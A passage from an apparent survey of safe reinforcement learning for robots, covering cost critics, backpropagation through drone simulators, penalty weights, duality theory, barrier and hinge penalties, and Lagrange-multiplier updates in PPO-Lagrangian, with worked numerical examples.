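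Gao and colleagues raise the cost predictions only near known unsafe states. Their algorithm stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. Each stored state contributes a similarity of ξ/(l² + ξ), where l is its distance from the current state and ξ = 0.001. The similarity is 1 at a distance of 0 and only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the extra cost falls quickly with distance. The algorithm takes the square root of the summed similarities of the nearest stored states, rescales it and adds it to the critic's target. It reduces the weight of this extra cost when predictions exceed the costs measured in recent episodes, which keeps the policy from becoming too conservative.

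Training on a fixed dataset makes underestimates harder to notice, because it never executes the policy's actions and so never reveals which ones are dangerous. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) requires the critic's average prediction for unsafe and unfamiliar actions to stay above a chosen level. *Don't Trade Off Safety* uses the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as Wu and colleagues do, although this rules out some safe policies.

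*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) uses a different kind of correction. If the cost critic predicts that the actor's action exceeds the budget, the algorithm samples small random changes to that action, 15 for walking tasks and 63 for navigation. It picks the candidate that best balances a small change against a low predicted excess, and an extra loss term pulls the actor towards it. The robot still carries out the actor's own action, so the correction affects only training. The final loss is divided by 1 + λ, as the advantage is in PPO-Lagrangian.

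Before comparing candidates with the budget, SGPC subtracts an estimate of the critic's error from its predictions. This estimate is the average prediction on a batch minus the average discounted cost of recent episodes. If the average prediction is 18 and the average cost is 23, the estimated error is −5, and subtracting it raises every prediction by 5. Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic, because the batch contains states from the middle of episodes while the measured cost covers whole episodes. The correction also shifts every prediction equally, so it cannot fix a critic whose predictions are too high in safe places and too low in dangerous ones.

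They tested the trained policies on simulated robots with a budget of 25, running 100 episodes for each of five training runs.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian: return / cost | SAC with SGPC: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, with a speed limit | 920.5 / 27.1 | 2831.3 / 1.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| PointButton1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

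SGPC lowered the cost on all four tasks and raised the return on two. On CarGoal1 and PointButton1, its return was about a tenth lower and it used less than 60% of the budget, so part of its safety comes from extra caution. The ablation experiments remove other parts of the method but not the error estimate, so they don't measure how much that estimate contributes.

### Backpropagation through a simulator

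Some simulators can compute derivatives of their own physics. If x_k is the state of the machine at step k and a_k is its action, the simulator supplies the effect of each on the next state. Training runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, adds up a loss ℓ(x_k, a_k) at each step and applies the chain rule backwards through the whole run:

dL/dθ = Σ_k [ (∂ℓ/∂x_k)(dx_k/dθ) + (∂ℓ/∂a_k)(da_k/dθ) ]

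The term dx_k/dθ contains the effects of all earlier actions on the current state. The gradient requires no critic and is exact for the simulated run, but its accuracy for the real system depends on how accurately the simulator models the physics.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, trained a drone this way to fly through clutter with a depth camera. Their loss has four terms:

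L = 1·L_v + 2·L_c + 0.01·L_a + 0.001·L_j

The velocity term, L_v, penalises the difference between the desired velocity and the drone's average velocity over two seconds. Averaging lets the drone swerve briefly around a tree with little penalty.

**Obstacle avoidance, L_c.** Let x be the gap in metres between the drone's edge and the nearest obstacle, and v_c the speed at which the drone approaches that obstacle. The loss at each step is

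v_c × [ max(1 − x, 0)² + 2.5 ln(1 + e^(−32x)) ]

The first term in the brackets takes effect within one metre of the obstacle, and the second rises steeply in the last few centimetres. The published formula has a plus sign in the exponent, which would make the barrier grow with distance, but a successor paper specifies a minus sign. At an approach speed of 4 m/s, the loss is 1.0 at half a metre, about 3.6 at 10 centimetres and about 10.9 at contact. At 1 m/s these losses are a quarter as large, and for a hovering drone the loss is zero at any distance. The drone can therefore pass close to an obstacle without penalty as long as it isn't moving towards the obstacle.

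The smoothness terms L_a and L_j are the average squared acceleration and the average squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). They discourage large or abrupt commands that a real drone couldn't follow.

The loss has no cost budget. The four fixed weights alone determine how much safety the drone trades for speed.

A change in acceleration alters the velocity, which alters the position at every later step, so early actions have a much larger effect than late ones in a long run. Over 150 steps, the first action affects the final position about 150 times as much as the last one does. Gradients from distant obstacles then outweigh the rest, even though the camera could not yet have detected those obstacles. Zhang and colleagues shrink the gradient by a factor of e^(−0.92Δt) each time it passes back through a step of Δt = 1/15 second, so the position at any moment mainly affects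 the training of actions taken about a second earlier. Without this decay, training was slower and the drone crashed more often.

The trained network runs on a $21 computer and flew a real drone through a forest at up to 20 m/s, twice the top speed of an earlier system that learned by imitation. It also avoided moving obstacles, although it had trained only with static ones. Six drones flew through a narrow gate in opposite directions without communicating. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 90% in complex environments, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, and their training reached its highest reward with a tenth of the samples that PPO needed. Most test conditions had only about ten flights, which is too few to measure a low crash rate.

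### Why a binary collision cost fails in a simulator

A cost of 1 for contact and 0 otherwise provides no useful gradient. The chain rule multiplies the slope of the cost by the slope of the physics, and a binary cost is flat on both sides of x = 0. If a small change in the weights reduces an overlap from 2 centimetres to 1 centimetre, the cost stays at 1, so the gradient is zero even for a drone that crashes on every flight.

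Adding randomness doesn't give backpropagation a useful gradient when the cost only records whether the drone collided. Suppose the gap is x = θ + noise, where the noise has a standard normal distribution, and the cost is 1 if the drone collides (x < 0) and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0, the drone collides half the time, and raising θ reduces that probability at a rate of about 0.40 per unit. A sampled policy gradient gives the correct slope of −0.40 on average, because it weights each observed collision by how a change in θ would alter its probability. Backpropagation differentiates the cost of each flight separately and gets zero every time, so its average is also zero.

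A designer therefore needs a cost that changes before contact, such as the hinges and barriers described earlier. The drone's loss does this, but it is practically flat beyond one metre. At 5 m/s a drone needs several metres to stop, so the penalty begins too late.

### Successors to the drone loss

Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, identify that late start as one weakness of the loss. Another is that it penalises only motion towards the nearest obstacle, so a drone can fly fast alongside a wall or sideways out of its camera's view. They add a penalty on speed near any obstacle, whatever the direction:

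L_near = ‖v‖ × exp( −2 max(0, x − δ) )

Here ‖v‖ is the drone's speed and δ is a safety radius. The gradient with respect to velocity weakens with distance and points in the direction of travel, so a training step reduces speed. Two further changes penalise sideways flight and turn the camera towards the route ahead.

They compared ClearNav with a policy using the older collision loss, flying each 2,304 times across 18 new simulated scenarios. Collisions fell from 8.2% to 2.9%, while average speed rose from 2.24 to 3.39 m/s. Because the two policies had trained at different speeds, the team ran a further comparison with equal speed commands and only the new proximity penalty. Collisions again fell, from 8.4% to 2.6%, which is good evidence that the penalty itself helps. The penalty made no measurable difference on scenes like those used in training, where both policies succeeded about 99%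 of the time. With moving obstacles, ClearNav's collision rate was 26.1%, against 36.0% for the other policy, but the difference was not statistically significant. Slowing down may be the wrong response to an approaching obstacle.

Both drone systems treat the drone as a moving point during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe*, backpropagate through a model that also includes the drone's rotation. Their network commands thrust and rotation rates directly, which rules out paths that a separate flight controller couldn't follow. They report that it had the highest success rate and the smoothest flight of the methods they compared, and that it reached 7.5 m/s in a real forest.

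### Learned world models

When no differentiable simulator exists, an algorithm can instead train a network, called a world model, to predict the next state, reward and cost from the current state and action. It can then backpropagate through predicted episodes, or evaluate the critics at the predicted states as well.

SPOWL, the system that Latyshev and colleagues built, takes the second approach. Apart from a term that encourages exploration, its policy loss is

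−Q_r + λΔ + (μ/2)Δ², Δ = Q_c − 0.1

averaged over predicted states, with a penalty that is active when the predicted cost is too high. The squared term, with weight μ, strengthens the response to large violations. The gradient reaches the policy through the critics, so errors in the cost critic still matter. The world model adds errors of its own. Unsafe steps are rare in the data, and early in training the model's short-range cost predictions were too optimistic.

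After 5 million steps on PointGoal1, SPOWL had a return of 26.9 and a cost of 1.5. TD-MPC2, which SPOWL builds on, ignores safety and had a return of 27.5 and a cost of 52.3. On the harder PointGoal2, SPOWL had a much lower cost than TD-MPC2 (4.8 versus 179.0) but only half the return (13.7 versus 27.4). SPOWL also uses its world model to plan three steps ahead while the robot is running, so its policy gradient accounts for only part of these results.

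### Scaling reward against cost

All these losses add a reward term to a cost term, and the two can differ greatly in size. PPO implementations often normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the algorithm does this after adding the terms, the larger one drowns the smaller. Take four actions, with reward advantages of ±100, cost advantages of ±1 and λ = 1:

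| Action | A_R | A_C | Normalised after adding | Normalised before adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Fast and safe | 100 | −1 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Slow and dangerous | −100 | 1 | −1.01 | −2 |
| Slow and safe | −100 | −1 | −0.99 | 0 |

If the reward and cost advantages are added before being normalised, training reinforces the dangerous fast action almost as strongly as the safe one, because dividing the sum by 100 shrinks both terms equally. Dividing by 1 + λ doesn't help, for the same reason. Normalising each advantage before adding gives the two equal influence, so training reinforces only the action that is both fast and safe. The same choice arises in group-relative updates, which are often used for large robot models.

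With separate normalisation, the penalty weight no longer means "reward per unit of cost", because rewards and costs are now measured in standard deviations that change from batch to batch. If nearly every action in a batch has the same cost, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. The algorithm must also keep the original costs to compare with the budget. SafePO has separate switches for normalising rewards and costs, and reports that normalising rewards did not always improve results.

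An algorithm can also balance the gradients themselves, by dividing each by its length:

g = g_r/‖g_r‖ − λ g_c/‖g_c‖

Suppose a network has two weights, with reward gradient g_r = (100, 0) and cost gradient g_c = (0, 1). At λ = 1, a step of length 0.1 along the raw difference g_r − λg_c = (100, −1) lowers the cost by only 0.001. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the direction to (1, −1), and a step of the same length then lowers the cost by 0.07. The expected gain in reward falls from 10 to about 7.

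Dividing by length also discards each gradient's strength. In the speed example, both gradients become 1 at every speed between 0 and 5. With λ = 0.9 the robot accelerates to 5, with λ = 1.1 it slows to a stop, and with λ = 1 it stays at its starting speed. No fixed λ brings it to the best permitted speed of 2. Dividing by a slowly updated average of past lengths avoids much of this problem, because a gradient that shrinks as the robot nears its best speed still contributes less to the update.

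## Using a fixed penalty weight

The simplest way to set the penalty weight λ is to choose a number before training and keep it. The algorithm then maximises J_R − λJ_C as if it were an ordinary return. In the speed example, this objective is 10θ − (1 + λ)θ², and setting its slope to zero gives

θ = 5/(1 + λ)

| λ | Speed θ | Return J_R | Cost J_C | Budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 25 | Exceeded |
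| 1 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | Exceeded |
| 1.5 | 2 | 16 | 4 | Met exactly |
| 3 | 1.25 | 10.94 | 1.56 | Mostly unused |

With λ = 1 the robot exceeds the budget by more than half, and with λ = 3 it gets about a third less return than it could have. Training finds the exact maximum of the objective in both cases, so the problem is the objective itself.

The right weight, 1.5, is the ratio of the two gradients at the best permitted speed, 6/4. It is also the rate at which the best return increases with the budget, so raising the budget from 4 to 4.1 raises the best return from 16 to about 16.15. A designer can't calculate this ratio in advance, because it depends on the policy that training is supposed to find.

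### Finding a weight by trial and error

With one cost, a larger weight generally means a lower cost, so a designer can find the right weight by bisection. The designer trains with a weight in the middle of a range, checks whether the cost is over or under budget, and keeps the half of the range that must contain the right weight. In the speed example, starting from a range of 0 to 10, the weights 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875 and 1.5625 give costs of 0.69, 2.04, 4.94, 3.02 and 3.81. Getting within 5% of the budget takes five complete training runs. Real training is noisy, so each weight may need several runs.

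*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues against using fixed penalties for strict requirements. Its example, which comes from deep learning on images rather than control, is training a classifier while removing at least half of its connections. Finding a fixed weight by bisection took five steps, while a method that adjusts the weight during training needed one run. On a similar task, adjusting the weight made a run only 1.6% longer.

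Bisection is hard to extend to several costs, because changing one weight alters the behaviour that all the other costs measure. Roy and colleagues' failed search over three weights shows how quickly the number of runs grows with each added weight.

A designer can also try a wide range of weights and measure the return at each. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a sweep of eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised value. On CarGoal, a navigation task with a simulated car, even a weight of 0.3 reduced the return too much.

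A weight found for one task is a poor guide to the weight needed for another. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used fixed weights of 20 to 30 for simulated walking and running robots and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation, mainly because rewards were in the thousands for locomotion and in the tens for navigation. The cost budget was 25 for every task. Mean costs were between 0 and 2.4 on the four locomotion tasks and between 58 and 99 on three of the four navigation tasks. On the fourth navigation task, the mean cost was 20 but the return was about zero. The locomotion costs were low partly by design, since the aim was to keep the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes within budget. The two methods with adjustable weights that the paper tested also failed on the navigation tasks, so the choice of weight was not the only problem there.

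A weight can also become wrong when the environment changes. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the weight at 0.06 and varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27, but the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes was 41, 82 and 177. They trained only one policy per setting, but the increase is expected because the penalty per unit of cost stays the same while more hazards add cost on the way to the goal.

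*HASARD* (2025), a set of tasks built on the video game Doom, includes a version of PPO that subtracts the cost from the reward. On one task, this version ended with a cost of 3.67, while methods that track the budget ended near 50, but it earned about 40% less reward than the best of those methods. On another task, its cost was 24.04, while theirs ended near 5.

### A problem that no weight solves

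Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which no right weight exists, unlike the cases so far, where the difficulty was finding it. The aim is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise a loss of cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.5. The loss falls as x rises, so the best permitted choice is the largest x within the limit, π/6, where the loss is about 0.87.

With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x). Lagrange multiplier theory suggests c = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, the ratio of the slopes at π/6.

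| x | Loss | Cost | Weighted sum, c ≈ 0.58 | Weighted sum, c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| π/6 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.62 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

With the supposedly correct weight, π/6 is the worst point in the range: the slope is zero there because the weighted sum is at its maximum. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which uses none of what the limit allows. When c = 1, the minimum occurs at both ends.

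This happens because each extra unit of cost reduces the loss by more than the one before. The first 0.5 units of cost reduce the loss by only 0.13, and the next 0.5 reduce it by 0.87. With a fixed penalty weight, if accepting some cost lowers the total of loss plus weighted cost, accepting the maximum cost lowers it further. In the speed example, each extra unit of cost reduces the loss by less, so beyond some point more cost no longer lowers the total.

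A robot could face the cos/sin situation if, say, a slightly risky shortcut saved almost no time and a very risky one saved a lot. But a controller can randomise between the two extremes, which replaces the curve of possible trade-offs with a straight line. Choosing x = 0 or x = π/2 by coin toss gives an average cost of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.87 for the single x that has the same cost.

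### The zero-duality-gap theorem

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, turned this observation into a theorem. For each weight λ, let D(λ) be the highest value that any policy can give the Lagrangian:

D(λ) = max over policies of [ J_R − λ(J_C − d) ]

D(λ) is never below the best return within the budget, P*. For a feasible policy, the second term can only add to the score. The lowest value of D(λ) is therefore the tightest upper bound on P* that weights can supply, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. In the speed example,

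D(λ) = 25/(1 + λ) + 4λ

which is 25 at λ = 0, 16.5 at λ = 1 and 18.25 at λ = 3. Its minimum is 16, at λ = 1.5. This equals the best return within the budget, so the gap is zero. In the cos/sin problem without randomisation, the gap is not zero.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning with any number of costs if these conditions hold:

- All rewards and costs are bounded.
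- At least one policy stays strictly below every budget (Slater's condition).
- The policy can be any rule that assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state.

The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies, there is a third whose frequencies are halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are halfway between theirs too. The best return is therefore a concave function of the budget, unlike in the cos/sin example.

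A neural network can't represent every possible rule, so a gap can reappear. If the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the gap is at most a constant times ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100ε times the constant, because small errors in action probabilities add up over a long horizon. Paternain and colleagues admit that most networks used in practice don't satisfy this condition, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution. For example, when a drone faces a tree, a single normal distribution can't put half its probability on passing to the left and half on passing to the right without also making the drone likely to fly into the tree.

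The theorem also assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which the policy must meet its budget under the worst transition probabilities in a range. The duality gap is positive in this case and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

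### Why the best weight may not give the best policy

Two years after the theorem, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gave a counterexample to what many readers would take the theorem to mean. A robot moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at each choice, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

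To solve the problem with fixed weights, give the robot 1 point per step at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2:

| Weights | What maximises the score | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base at every chance | No |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 for ever | No |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in region 2 for ever | No |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything at all | Only by luck |

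This is compatible with the zero gap. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 every policy scores 1 per step, and subtracting the two required thirds leaves 1/3, which is the largest share of time that a policy meeting the requirements can spend at the base. The theorem guarantees only that the values agree. The best constrained policy is therefore among the maximisers at the best weight, but there may be many others, and some of them break the requirements. Here every policy is a maximiser, so knowing the best weight does not help to find the best constrained policy.

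Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be common. An unconstrained problem always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained problem often needs one that does. When only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, they must tie with non-randomised ones at the best weight. Suppose the fast route from the background section has a reward of 10 and a cost of 6, and the slow route has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2. The fast route scores higher when λ is below 1, the slow route scores higher when λ is above 1, and every mixture of the two scores the same at λ = 1.

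Their remedy is to feed the multipliers to the policy as extra inputs. During training the algorithm samples many values of λ, and the network learns what to do for each one. During operation a simple rule keeps updating them:

λ_i ← max( 0, λ_i + η × (required share − actual share in the last few steps) )

When the robot spends too little time in region 1, λ₁ rises until the network sends it there, and then falls again. The multiplier records how far behind the robot is. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, if the network has learned the best response to every λ, the long-run averages meet every requirement and the return falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η.

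The method was tested in a square area where a robot had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, of 200,000 steps each, met all four requirements. The robot had no other task, so the test didn't measure how much return the method preserves. The guarantee covers only long-run averages, which is a drawback for safety because at any moment the robot may be following a policy that would break a requirement if it continued. The robot also has to keep measuring how well it is meeting the requirements throughout its working life.

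### Penalising only the excess

A plain weighted penalty charges for every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. The alternative is to charge only for the excess:

maximise J_R − κ · max(0, J_C − d)

In the speed example, the penalty is zero below θ = 2, so the return's positive slope pushes the speed up. Just above θ = 2, the combined slope is 6 − 4κ, which is negative for any κ above 1.5, so the maximum is at exactly θ = 2 whether κ is 2 or 200. Penalties like this are called exact because κ only has to exceed the right multiplier, whereas a plain weight has to equal it. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism.

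Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called P3O on this idea. Its loss is

L = L_R + κ Σ_i max(0, L_Ci)

L_R is PPO's clipped loss for reward. L_Ci is a clipped estimate of how much the new policy will exceed budget i. It adds the current excess, scaled by 1 − γ, to the change predicted by the cost advantages. While every L_Ci is negative, the update is ordinary PPO. P3O can start from a policy that is over budget, unlike methods that need a feasible starting point. In the tests, its final costs were close to the limits, for example 46 against a budget of 50.

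Zhang and colleagues state that P3O's penalty is exact if κ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier. Their proof assumes that the best permitted policy also minimises the Lagrangian, but this assumption fails in the cos/sin problem. The multiplier there is about 0.58, yet the loss with a hinge penalty and κ = 0.6 still has its minimum at π/2. The total is 0.3 at that point and 0.87 at the right answer. The right answer has the lowest total only when κ exceeds √3 ≈ 1.73, which is three times the multiplier. With a large enough κ, the hinge penalty therefore solves a problem that no plain weight can solve, but the theorem's threshold for κ can be too low.

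Making κ very large to be safe causes other problems. P3O predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error of its objective grows in proportion to κ. The slope also jumps at the budget. In the speed example with κ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope at θ = 2.01 is about −34, so a single step moves θ to −1.4 and the robot drives backwards. Zhang and colleagues either raise κ gradually up to a maximum or normalise the advantages, and they report that with normalised advantages, one value of κ works well across tasks. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses the normalised version with a separate κ for each constraint, and *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related method that changes κ on a fixed schedule.

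### Log barriers

A hinge acts once the policy is over budget, or is about to be. A log barrier acts earlier:

maximise J_R + (1/t) · log(d − J_C)

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so the cost at the maximum is always strictly below the budget. A larger t confines the barrier's effect to costs closer to the budget.

| Penalty in the speed example | Speed θ | Cost | Return |
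|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, κ = 1 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| Hinge, κ = 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Hinge, κ = 10 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Barrier, t = 1 | 1.85 | 3.41 | 15.06 |
| Barrier, t = 10 | 1.98 | 3.93 | 15.90 |

The barrier's gradient is −g_c / (t(d − J_C)), so the barrier acts like a penalty with weight 1 / (t(d − J_C)), which grows as the remaining budget d − J_C shrinks. At the two solutions in the table, that weight is 1.71 and 1.52, close to the ideal 1.5.

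Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, added this barrier to PPO's objective. They showed that with m constraints it lowers the return by at most m/t. Their argument holds when the problem has no misleading peaks like those in the cos/sin example. The losses in the speed example, 0.94 for t = 1 and 0.10 for t = 10, agree with this bound. In their experiments, a larger t led to higher reward, higher constraint cost and slower learning. Because the effect always went in the same direction, they could find a good t by bisection, though this again requires repeated training.

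The barrier keeps pushing the cost down even when the policy is well below its limit. In a task where a robot collects apples and may pick up one bomb per episode on average, IPO's policy picked up about 0.25. Constrained Policy Optimization's policy picked up the full 1 allowed, for about the same reward. IPO's lower number is an advantage if fewer bombs are better even below the limit. In the speed example, staying far below the limit only reduces the return.

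A more serious limitation is that the logarithm is undefined when the cost is at or above the budget. Zhang and colleagues criticise IPO because it needs a feasible policy at the start, or a separate recovery procedure to find one. Even from a feasible start, a finite step can cross the barrier. With θ = 0, t = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the speed goes to 1, then 1.79, then 2.39, where the cost is 5.7 and the objective is undefined.

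### Where fixed weights are enough

Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be better for soft preferences, such as smooth movement or low energy use, where any limit would be arbitrary because no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. They also grant that a fixed weight requires no additions to standard training, that moderate tuning often gives a usable result, and that constrained training can be harder to stabilise. A model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on new data. Their experiments concern classifiers and small mathematical problems, so they provide little direct evidence about robots.

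Fixed weights are standard in robot locomotion. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) adds up 14 weighted terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. *CLOT* (2026), a system for remotely controlling a humanoid, gives a weight of −10 to each penalty for exceeding limits on joint position, joint speed and torque. *HLO-AMP* (2026), which trains robots to walk and handle objects, uses weights of +10 for the task, −10 for contact forces above 6,000 newtons and −0.5 for slipping feet.

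Many of these penalties apply only beyond a hardware limit. The one in *Shape Your Body* (2026) is 40 times the average amount by which the joints exceed their position limits. This helps explain why a fixed weight can work. If the budget for this excess is zero, the excess can't fall below it, so a plain weighted penalty is the same as a hinge on the budget. Suppose the speed example penalized max(0, θ − 2) instead of θ². Any weight above 6 would then give exactly θ = 2, so the designer would only have to choose a large enough weight.

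The penalty weights still have to be tuned, however. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) uses one table of weights for three similar four-legged robots and separate tables for two humanoids from the same manufacturer. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues replaced many penalty terms with explicit constraints and tuned only one reward coefficient. They trained walking controllers for several legged robots this way, in simulation and on real machines.

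One advantage of a fixed weight is that the objective doesn't change while the network learns. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Tetteh and Fleming compared their fixed weight with one that changed in response to recent costs. The run with the reactive weight reached a return of 2,715 during training, but its final policy scored −628. Three runs with a fixed weight of 20 averaged 2,656. The reactive result comes from a single run, and they don't conclude that fixed weights are better in general.

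## Adjusting the penalty weight during training

A designer can't calculate the right penalty weight in advance, but the costs measured during training show whether the current weight is too low or too high. If the policy is over its budget, λ should rise, and if it is under, λ can fall. PPO-Lagrangian repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record every reward and cost.
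2. Average the total costs of the episodes to estimate J_C.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).
4. Update the policy with the combined advantage, using the new λ.
5. Refit the reward critic and the cost critic.

The step size η determines how fast λ changes. With a budget of 25 and η = 0.035, an average cost of 45 raises λ by 0.7 and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.35. λ can't fall below zero, because a negative value would reward the policy for unsafe behaviour. The code library OmniSafe passes the excess cost to a standard optimiser, which may rescale it, so λ doesn't always change by exactly η(J_C − d). Some methods give each state its own multiplier, but most use one λ for the whole policy.

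### Dual ascent and the two timescales

Step 3 comes from D(λ), the function in the zero-duality-gap theorem that gives the highest value any policy can give the Lagrangian at weight λ. D is lowest at the best weight, and its slope at any λ is d − J_C, where J_C is the cost of the best policy for that λ. In the speed example, the best speed for λ = 1 is 2.5, so the slope is 4 − 6.25 = −2.25. The negative slope means that D falls as λ rises, so step 3 raises λ towards the minimum. Textbooks usually minimise a loss, which turns the curve upside down, so they call this rule dual ascent.

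The measured slope is correct only if the policy has finished adapting to the current λ. Suppose λ has just reached 1.5, the right value, while the robot is still moving at a speed of 3. Its cost is 9, which is 5 over the budget, so step 3 keeps raising λ. By the time the robot has slowed to 2, λ is too high, so the robot slows down further.

Convergence proofs usually avoid this problem by making λ change more slowly than the policy, so the policy always stays close to the best one for the current weight. But in practice, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out, training may go through many policies that exceed the budget before a slow multiplier takes full effect.

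### Typical settings and what goes wrong

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran plain PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of 25, an initial penalty weight λ of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and no cap on λ. For their more reactive rules, they capped λ at 100. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) used a cap of 10.

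| Setting | Typical value | Symptom if too low | Symptom if too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial λ | 0 to 0.001 | Costs far over budget early on | The robot barely moves at first |
| Step size η | 0.035 | The cost stays over budget for a long time | λ jumps with every noisy batch, and the return drops |
| Cap on λ | 10, 100 or none | The cost settles above the budget | λ can grow far beyond any useful value |

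These values depend on the units. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the right λ is also 10 times as large, and training with the same η takes longer to reach it.

A multiplier can also grow without limit if no policy can meet the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 but no policy can get its cost below 30. Then J_C − d is always at least 5, and with η = 0.035, λ rises by at least 0.175 per batch, or 175 over 1,000 batches. D(λ) has no minimum and keeps falling as λ grows. Because PPO-Lagrangian divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ, the reward's share of each update shrinks to 1/176 when λ reaches 175. The training record shows λ climbing almost linearly, the cost levelling off above the budget and the return collapsing. Training once on cost alone can test for this problem. If the cost still ends above the budget, the budget or the cost function probably needs to change.

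The same thing can happen temporarily, for example while a walking robot still falls over in every episode. Once the robot has learned to walk, the accumulated λ has to come down. If λ has reached 175, a policy that stays 5 below the budget needs another 1,000 batches to bring it back to zero. Control engineers call this windup. Capping λ limits windup, but a cap below the right weight makes the budget unreachable. In the speed example, a cap of 1 holds the robot at a speed of 2.5 and a cost of 6.25.

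### Why the cost oscillates

Even when a good policy exists, λ and the cost often chase each other around the budget. The speed example is simple enough to show exactly when this happens. Let x be the distance of the speed from 2 and y the distance of λ from 1.5, and let r be the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. For small steps near this point, with time measured in policy steps,

dx/dt = −5x − 4y

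dy/dt = 16r·(x/4) = 4rx

The policy's combined gradient is 10 − 2(1 + λ)θ. It falls by 5 per unit of speed and by 4 per unit of λ, which gives the first equation. The second holds because the cost rises by 4 per unit of speed. Solutions of the form e^(st) must satisfy

s² + 5s + 16r = 0

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction coefficient 5 and stiffness 16r. The mass oscillates when 5² is less than 4 × 16r, that is, when r exceeds 25/64, or about 0.39.

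The table shows what happens when the robot starts at θ = 0 and λ = 0 with a policy learning rate of 0.1.

| r | Highest cost | Lowest cost afterwards | Cost after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.8 | Stays above 4 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With r = 0.1 the cost doesn't oscillate, but it reaches more than three times the budget and falls slowly. With r = 10 the cost exceeds the budget by the least, although λ swings between 1.95 and 1.25 before it settles. Above about r = 19, λ never settles. So the threshold of 0.39 predicts whether the cost will oscillate, but not which setting is best.

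The example has no noise, which makes the fast multiplier look better than it would in real training. At r = 10, η is 1, so an error of 1 in the estimated cost moves λ by 1, and the cost estimate from a batch can easily be off by more than that.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognised the standard rule as integral control, which adds up past errors and tends to react late. λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the budget. In one of their runs with Doggo, the simulated four-legged robot, the cost and λ oscillated in this way throughout training.

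Their remedy adds the two other terms of a PID controller, the most common type of industrial controller. After each batch, with Δ = J_C − d, the algorithm computes

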